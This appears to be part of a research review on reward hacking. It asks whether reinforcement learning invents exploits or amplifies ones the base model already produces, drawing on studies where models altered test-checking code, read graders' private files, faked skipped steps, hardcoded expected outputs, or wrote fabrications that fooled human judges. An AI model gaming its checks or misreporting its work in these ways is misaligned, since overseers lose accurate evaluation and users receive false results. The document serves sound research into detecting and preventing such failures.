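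### How far the seeding limits the result

The model wrote too few of these empty responses by itself. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses to the problems, about one in 9,200, belonged to any of the 14 types. Lyu and colleagues therefore took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replaced some with empty responses, and trained the model on the resulting set. Each type made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the set, and all 14 together made up about a quarter. A type that made up 4 per cent was nearly 370 times as common in the set as all 14 together had been in the model's natural output. In the later runs with two types, the two together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples.

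Three of the 36 runs had no seeding, and none of those three showed exploitation. At the natural rate, 300 steps would yield about eight responses of the seeded kind, whereas exploitation in the seeded runs began after the judge had rewarded between 234 and 804 of them. Best-of-16 selection would rarely have found one either, since sixteen draws from the unseeded model would include one about 0.2 per cent of the time.

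The experiment therefore shows which of several available exploits becomes dominant, and that making an exploit more common can cause training to adopt it. It can't show whether longer training would have found or invented one without that help. The detectors recognised only the 14 known types of exploit, so they would have missed any new type.

Exploitation also depended on difficulty. All of it occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight tries, and none on problems it had solved five to seven times. Because GRPO gives extra weight to a rare success, an accepted empty response counted about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems as on the easier ones. Wen and colleagues' reading model was in a similar position because it saw only a tenth of each story and so had few right answers to compete with its persuasive wrong ones.

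The predictions also did not cover what happened later in training. In three runs with two seeded types, the type that lost at first had replaced the winner by step 300. Lyu and colleagues explain that a response gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the others in its group. At first the others are mostly genuine attempts, which the judge often rejects on hard problems. Once the winning exploit fills the group, only a type with a still higher acceptance rate can gain. The final behaviour of these models thus depended on the changes earlier updates had made, and the exposure of the reference model's outputs did not predict it.

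### Weaknesses that training did not find

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted weaknesses in the judge rather than in the model. The judge gave extra points for one of four irrelevant features: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a rigid format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of tasks, instruction-following and health questions. The model learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight combinations, starting between step 68 and step 478.

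Exploitation began earlier when the exploitable feature already tended to occur in good answers. On the instruction-following tasks, good answers contained the favoured words slightly more often than poor ones, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was more typical of poor answers, and its exploitation began at step 478. Training that rewards good answers also makes their incidental features more common, so the model can start exploiting one of those features sooner.

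In the remaining two combinations, the model never learned to produce the feature. Wang and colleagues suspect that blessings are too rare in instruction-following, and the rigid format too rare in health answers, for training to have found them in the time available. This would support the view that reinforcement learning amplifies old errors, but they give no rates for the two features before training.

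### A claim that training creates failures

By contrast, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning "actively creates new failures" instead of passing on old ones. They trained models that take both images and text. In their main task, the model had to answer harmless questions about an image and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal. Under this reward, a much larger model used as the gold standard classed 42.6 per cent of the smallest model's outputs as exploiting the reward.

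In several settings, the trained model's outputs exploited the reward more often on questions where it outscored the reference model than across all questions. The gains in reward therefore came disproportionately from failures, which is evidence that reinforcement learning invents new errors.

This shows that the reward pushed the model towards failure, but not that the failures were new. Best-of-n selection, which only picks from the reference model's own answers, would give the same result. If a reference model refuses a harmless question one time in five, and the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for answering, best-of-4 returns a refusal 59 per cent of the time. Whenever the selected output scores higher than a single draw from the same model, it is a refusal. The first percentage is therefore 59 and the second is 100, although every refusal came from the reference model. To show that a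 failure was new, Yao and colleagues would have had to draw many answers to each question from the reference model and find hardly any refusals among them.

One of their own tests, an extreme case, points towards amplification. They rewarded a single exact refusal phrase with 5 points and gave every other response −1. Training reached high rewards, and it can only reinforce phrases that it samples, so this one almost certainly appeared among the early samples.

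### Siblings, parents and a control

Exploitation is often much more common in models trained with reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave language models practical computing tasks that offered dishonest shortcuts, such as reading the grader's private files, faking the result of a skipped step or altering the code that measures success. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Developers then refined V3 mainly with written examples and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 took a shortcut in 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of cases, depending on the group of tasks, and R1-Zero in 12 to 16 per cent.

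V3 and R1-Zero were both trained from the same pretrained model, which Thaman did not test. That model may have taken more shortcuts than V3, in which case part of the gap between V3 and R1-Zero would come from V3's training in good behaviour. Thaman describes the comparison as observational for this reason.

V3's dominant type of exploit was reading private information, whereas R1-Zero mostly faked steps and altered measurements. V3 provides too few cases to tell whether R1-Zero's exploits were a new kind of behaviour. The stated sample is about 275 observations per model, so V3's overall rate of 0.6 per cent is about two episodes. (Its rates for single groups of tasks, such as 0.4 per cent, would be less than half an episode each, so they can't be simple counts from that sample.) On harder versions of the tasks, V3's rate rose to 3.9 per cent with no change to its weights. If every task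 had the same 0.6 per cent rate and a judge always preferred the shortcut, choosing from 25 V3 draws per task would be enough to match R1-Zero's overall rate of 13.9 per cent.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) avoids the sibling problem by comparing four pairs of openly available models in which the second model was made by training the first further. Across eight settings, the second model exploited the instructions or scoring 32 to 170 per cent more often. The first models already exploited the tasks at a measurable rate, and even the largest increase was less than a tripling, so amplification could easily explain the averages. However, some of the first models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to exploit them at all. In those cases, training supplied the skill the exploit required, perhaps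 by making the model better at doing the task honestly.

Whether exploitation grows depends heavily on what the training rewards. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports an experiment on two models with different character training. Both were given programming problems with contradictory tests, which no honest solution can pass. After reinforcement learning on tasks deliberately made exploitable, the models cheated on 52 and 13 per cent of the problems, respectively. After the same kind of training on ordinary programming tasks, they cheated on 0.5 and 6.4 per cent. The first model's rate before training was also 0.5 per cent, so exploitable rewards made its cheating about a hundred times as common. Best-of-n selection would need roughly 150 draws to reach 52 per cent from the same starting point, again assuming equal rates and a judge that always preferred cheating.

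### What earlier fine-tuning leaves behind

The reference model's training history can determine which exploits are available. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task around the numbers game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the code that checks the solution. The proxy score measured whether the check passed, and the gold score measured whether the arithmetic solved the original problem.

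The researchers trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, using the proxy score as the main reward, and only two learned to cheat. They then tried a common preparatory step, in which a model first learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the almost 15,600 that passed the check. About 1.2 per cent of these had passed by cheating. After imitating them, the models still almost never cheated, but during reinforcement learning several models that had not learned to cheat before now did so. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating in 96 per cent of its answers.

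Khalifa and colleagues repeated the experiment, changing only one thing: they removed the cheating solutions. The same model then almost never cheated throughout reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78 per cent of the problems. Because only a small fraction of the examples differed, this is unusually clear evidence that those solutions caused the cheating. It also shows that a low starting rate of cheating can be misleading, since the model trained with the cheating solutions rarely cheated just before reinforcement learning made cheating its normal response.

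The two models also cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the examples, almost always altered the checking code, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always altered the problem to match an answer it could compute. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the examples taught a particular method as well as a readiness to cheat. But the models also differ in size, so a stricter test would be to train the same model with and without examples of each method.

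On a different set of programming problems, the trained models cheated by writing programs that returned the expected results of the visible tests, rather than by overriding the checks. Among programs that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 to 38 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the score. Training did increase a kind of cheating that it hadn't rewarded, but the original model already cheated this way occasionally, so this too could be amplification.

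### Evidence that separates the two readings

A higher error rate after training and a rising reward are each consistent with both invention and amplification. The best evidence for amplification is that researchers could predict or prevent an exploit by changing what the reference model was likely to write. In both cases, though, the researchers or their examples had introduced the behaviour. The two Countdown-Code models that learned to cheat without any examples are harder to classify. A test on 1,000 problems can easily miss something a model does once in 1,000 attempts. Training that goes through 4,000 problems five times would produce it at least 20 times, which might be enough for reinforcement learning to start amplifying it. Without a much larger sample from before training, nobody can say whether those two models invented their method or already used it very rarely.

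The best evidence that reinforcement learning assembles errors over many updates comes from later in training, when one exploit replaced another in a way the starting sample did not predict. Improved skills and declining recognition of fabrications also go beyond making existing outputs more frequent. Samples from intermediate versions of a model could show this process directly. An error might appear in samples from step 50 but not in an equally large set from step 0, and then become common with further training. In that case the first 50 steps would have made the error available and later steps would have amplified it, so both readings would be right about different stages of training.

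Most of this evidence concerns automatic checkers, and a person who looked at the output would reject stray punctuation or notice an altered test. The evidence shows how a model finds weaknesses during training, but not how it would learn to deceive people. The fabrications in Wei and colleagues' study are more like the errors that Wen and colleagues studied, but they developed differently. A given version of the model could identify fabrications from late in training more easily than early ones, which suggests that they became more numerous and more blatant. The juror had no list of evidence to check them against, so the model gained nothing by making them subtle. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, by contrast, the model's invented evidence became harder for people to see through after RLHF.

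## How to tell a surfaced error from a learned one

Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after RLHF, while Khan and colleagues varied the number of drafts without changing any weights. Each study covers only one method, so neither can show whether selection and training produce the same errors. A direct test would apply both methods to the same model with the same judge, then ask people to evaluate the wrong answers from each.

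### One model and one judge

Such an experiment needs three groups of outputs. For the first, the reference model answers each question once. For the second, it answers each question n times and a reward model picks one answer. For the third, the researchers train a copy of the reference model against the same reward model, and the copy answers each question once. People then judge outputs from all three groups under a time limit, without knowing which group each came from, and gold labels show which outputs are wrong.

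The researchers also need to optimise equally hard with both methods. The average proxy score is a better measure of this than KL divergence, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same effect. The researchers can increase n until the selected answers score as highly as the trained model's. If no practical n is large enough, they can use an earlier checkpoint of the trained model. If people then accept more of the trained model's wrong answers than of the selected ones, training makes errors more persuasive than selection does at the same proxy score.

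The researchers could instead match the share of answers that people approve. Suppose people accept 70 of every 100 answers from each method, and 15 of those 70 are wrong with best-of-n selection but 25 are wrong with reinforcement learning. The trained model then misleads people more often at the same approval rate.

The false positive rates should also be measured on the same questions, because some questions make wrong answers easier to believe. Wen and colleagues used questions that both models got wrong. A stricter experiment would let the reward model choose only among wrong draws, then compare its choice with the trained model's wrong answer to the same question. The accuracy of the two methods would then not affect the result.

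To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 65 and 55 per cent, the researchers would need about 370 wrong outputs from each method, nearly four times as many as Wen and colleagues used for each of their rates. Evaluating one method's wrong outputs would take less than 20 hours at three minutes each. Evaluators would also have to see correct outputs, or they could learn to reject everything. For comparison, Wen and colleagues' whole human study took 150 hours.

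No published study seems to have made this comparison with language models and human evaluators.

### What theory can and can't settle

Wahi's framework for comparing optimisation methods holds the task, the original model and the evaluation fixed, and considers three things that optimisation can change: the model's weights, the selection among its outputs, and a prompt that developers reuse for later questions. A prompt can spread a trick to many answers without training. In one commercial system, a revised prompt led a model to use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge then passed 80.0 per cent of the model's explanations, up from 23.1 per cent, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects. An experiment comparing selection with training should therefore use the same prompt for both.

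One of Wahi's results limits how much worse a judge's errors can become. If the judge's error always lies within a range of width M, moving the output distribution by d nats can raise the average error by at most

M × √(d/2)

On questions where every output is wrong, M is 1, because the judge's error is 1 when it accepts an output and 0 when it rejects it. In Wen and colleagues' first reading run, the false positive rate rose by 24 points. By this formula, a rise that large requires the wrong outputs to shift by at least 0.12 nats. Best-of-2 can shift them by up to 0.19 nats, so a large rise in the rate doesn't require a large change in the model.

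Wahi also proves that if one method can reach every output distribution that another can, the first method's worst possible overestimate is at least as large as the second's. In principle, training can imitate selection and do other things, so its worst overestimate could be larger. But Wahi does not assume that a given model can imitate every selection procedure, and training may never find the worst case.

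Distance doesn't rank the methods by harm either, because a smaller change to the distribution can do more harm. In a small example, a model gives three worthless outputs equally often, and the judge overrates one of them. One method moves the distribution by 0.28 nats but makes the overrated output rarer. Another moves it by only 0.013 nats but raises that output's share from 33 to 40 per cent.

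The framework includes no new experiments on language models, and its numerical illustration uses five invented outputs. Wahi concludes that it does not imply a universal safety ranking of the methods. Researchers therefore have to measure which method fools people more with a given judge.

### The closest experiment

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, made a similar comparison with images. The study compared the best of 16 images from the reference model, the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a single image from a version trained by reinforcement learning. People who did not know which model had produced an image checked whether it matched the description, for example whether a laptop was left of a pizza. Across 398 descriptions, they judged 70.4 per cent of the selected images and 75.9 per cent of the trained model's images correct.

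A judge model that takes both images and text accepted 34.7 per cent of the wrong selected images but only 18.8 per cent of the trained model's wrong images. As a share of all images, that is about 10 and 5 per cent. But the two methods had optimised for different judges, because a model of the same kind as the judge picked the selected images, while the training reward came from an object detector. Bhatnagar's explanation is that the wrong images such a picker chooses tend to contain errors that similar models overlook. The result therefore can't show that selection in general produces more convincing errors.

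Bhatnagar also used the training reward to pick among 16 images, so selection and training used the same judge. On the 258 descriptions whose objects the detector knew, 27.2 per cent of single images from the original model were correct, compared with 43.2 per cent after selection and 54.6 per cent after training. But automatic judges decided which images were correct, and Bhatnagar did not compare the two methods at equal proxy scores. The study also used people's judgments as the gold label, so it couldn't measure how often errors fooled people.

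### How far best-of-2 could go

In Wen and colleagues' study, false positive rates rose by 18 to 24 percentage points after RLHF. A short calculation, not in their paper, shows that selection could in principle cause rises this large.

This calculation covers the questions that both models got wrong and assumes that the reference model would get them wrong on every draw. In the first reading run, evaluators accepted 41.0 per cent of its wrong answers. If the model writes two answers to each question, and the evaluator is shown one they would accept whenever possible, they reject the result only when they would reject both answers. The probability of that is 0.59², or 34.8 per cent, so the false positive rate is 65.2 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for all three runs.

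| Task and training reward | One answer, before RLHF | Best of 2 before RLHF (calculated) | One answer, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 71.6% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 50.4% | 47.9% |

Best-of-2 can at most double an answer's probability, so the false positive rate could have risen this much without any new kind of error, but this doesn't show that RLHF worked that way. Wen and colleagues' examples suggest that the style of the wrong answers also changed. Finding out how often the reference model already wrote in that style would require samples from it.

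The calculation also makes two assumptions that favour selection. The first is that the evaluator's verdicts on two answers to the same question are independent. If people accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers on half the questions and 62 per cent on the other half, the average would still be 41 per cent, but best-of-2 would raise it to only 61 per cent.

The second assumption is that the selector can predict the evaluator's verdict perfectly, which even another person couldn't do. The programming evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63, which would imply a false positive rate of about 43 per cent with two draws and 52 per cent with three if one evaluator picked the program and another judged it. The correlation includes verdicts on correct programs, so evaluators may agree less about incorrect ones. A reward model would probably need more draws than a person, and a poor one might never reach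 the rate measured after RLHF.

Errors can also become more common among accepted answers simply because the questions are harder. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), experts rechecked solutions that an automatic verifier had passed, with the problems grouped by how many attempts the model needed before a solution passed. They found 28 per cent of the solutions wrong in the group that needed the fewest attempts, and 35 and 49 per cent in the groups that needed more. When a model fails repeatedly, a solution that finally passes is more likely to be one the verifier wrongly accepted.

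### Searching the reference model's outputs

Researchers can check whether the reference model also makes the trained model's errors. The simplest way is to take a wrong answer that fooled people and calculate how likely each model was to write it. If the trained model was at most 16 times as likely as the reference model to write it, best-of-16 could in principle have raised the answer's probability as much.

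A larger ratio is harder to interpret. If training raises the probability of each token in a 200-token answer by 3 per cent, the whole answer becomes about 370 times as likely. The trained model might make the same mistake only as often as the reference model did, but prefer slightly different wording for it.

Researchers also need to count how often each type of error occurs. They could draw 10,000 answers from the reference model and look for invented quotations, for example. If they find none, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, because at that rate a sample of 10,000 would contain no invented quotations only 5 per cent of the time. Best-of-64 would then return an invented quotation at most about 2 per cent of the time. If the trained model invents a quotation in a third of its answers, selection from 64 drafts can't explain that rate.

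This limit applies to the average over all questions, so individual questions can exceed it. Suppose the 10,000 draws consist of 100 answers to each of 100 questions, and the model makes the error on only one question, with a 1 in 50 chance per answer. There is then a 13 per cent chance that none of the 10,000 answers contains the error. On that question, best-of-64 could return the error 73 per cent of the time.

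Finding no examples of an error in 10,000 draws also doesn't show that training created it, because training usually draws many more answers. One training run by Lyu and colleagues produced 76,800 responses. An error with a rate of 3 in 10,000 would appear about 23 times in that many responses, even if training never made it more common.

Bhatnagar's results show how much the number of draws matters. The trained model solved 20 image descriptions that the original model failed to solve in 128 tries. The original model solved 10 of them when given 1,024 tries. These were correct images, but too few draws could miss a rare error in the same way. The original model's success rate on the other 10 could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

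An error's starting frequency also doesn't reliably predict how soon training will make it dominant. *SimHack* (2026), which predicts when at least half of a model's outputs will exploit the reward, found that models with a higher starting rate in its coding tasks did not necessarily reach that point sooner.

### Removing the judge

As soon as developers stop using the judge, an error that was common only because of selection returns to its original rate, but a habit learned in training remains in the weights. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends that reports of reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

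If an error persists, the weights hold it, but it may not be new. It would also persist if the reference model already made it and training amplified it.

A rise in errors on questions the judge never scored is also a sign of learning. When Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on programming problems instead of the numbers game, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate of cheating was 41 per cent, up from 4 per cent before training. No judge selected these answers, so the change must come from the weights. But best-of-16 from the original model could have reached 48 per cent with a judge that always preferred cheating.

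Another model, Qwen3-8B, had a cheating rate of 3 per cent after imitating examples and 17 per cent after reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning triggered the cheating as well as amplifying it. But if the model cheated equally often on every problem, selection among only six draws could raise the rate from 3 to 17 per cent.

An error may be learned even if it doesn't carry over to new questions. Yue and Vance found that rewarded wrong answers formed as training repeated the same questions, and mostly stayed on those questions. Testing only on new questions would miss these errors, so researchers should also sample single answers to the training questions from both models.

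### Asking a second judge

A second judge with different weaknesses can help show what an error exploits. Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts and had models from two other families judge its wrong answers. The table shows how many of those answers they accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
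| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three together | 44% | 55% |

The errors therefore exploited more than a quirk of one judge. But all three judges worked in a similar way, reading an answer and deciding whether it looked right. When Zhou made Qwen3-4B write its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging, it accepted about 1 per cent of the wrong answers. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem. In a programming experiment, it helped larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

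Zhou's comparison of answers before and after training is limited evidence of learning because it uses only one earlier answer for each later one, and another draw from the untrained model might have convinced all three judges. After training, all three accepted 255 wrong answers where they had not all accepted the earlier answer. For 117 of these, none had accepted the earlier answer.

Zhou also tested selection on programming problems. Picking the best of 16 programs by the model's own verdict widened the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true success rate from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the success rate rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. Training and selection both inflated the judge's verdicts, but Zhou tested them on different tasks and without human evaluators.

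A useful next step would be to have Qwen3-4B pick among many wrong answers from the untrained model and show its choices to Llama and Gemma. If their acceptance rates rose as much as in the table, selection could account for the extra persuasiveness with these judges. If they rose less at the same Qwen acceptance rate, training would have produced errors that fool judges more broadly.

### When selection starts from a trained model

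The result of each test depends on which model is the reference. A product can use best-of-n selection on a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so selection may surface errors the model learned during that training.

Suppose a model invents a quotation once in 100,000 answers, and reinforcement learning raises the rate to one in 50. A product then samples 16 answers from the trained model and returns the one chosen by a judge that always prefers invented quotations. Users see invented quotations in 28 per cent of the answers they receive. Researchers who sample the trained model soon find the error and classify it as surfaced, while those who sample the original model probably find no examples in 10,000 draws and classify the error as learned. Both processes contributed, since training multiplied the error's rate by 2,000 and selection multiplied it by another 14.

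Separating the two contributions requires testing both models with and without selection, as Bhatnagar did for images. The table gives the percentage of images that two automatic judges both marked correct.

| Model | One image | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.2 | 58.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 68.0 | 77.8 |

Selection added about 18 points to the original model's result and 10 to the trained model's. A table of the wrong answers that people accept would similarly show how much selection adds to training. Selection might add little if the trained model's answers were already very similar. In a coding experiment by Bagirov and colleagues, reinforcement learning made the model more confident in its outputs and reduced their variety. Less variety means fewer rare errors for selection to pick out, but also fewer correct alternatives when most drafts share a mistake.

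Developers can also train a model specifically for selection. Bagirov and colleagues' method rewards a group of answers according to the best one in it. This improved their measure of the best answer by up to 3.7 percentage points over other methods. Their judge was a set of program tests. With a judge shaped by people's weaknesses, one convincing wrong answer could earn the reward for its whole group. Single answers from such a model could then look safer than the answers users receive after selection.

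Each stage can also reinforce an error from the one before. Wahi describes a system in which a prompt makes an exploit more common, selection then favours it, and training on the selected answers makes it permanent. The KL formula for best-of-n covers only the selection step, because it measures distance from the model that wrote the candidates, not from the original model. Wahi recommends keeping the rejected candidates and records of the prompts, judges and training data, and testing the combined system even if developers have already tested each part. With these records and copies of the earlier models, developers could trace an error to the stage where it became common.
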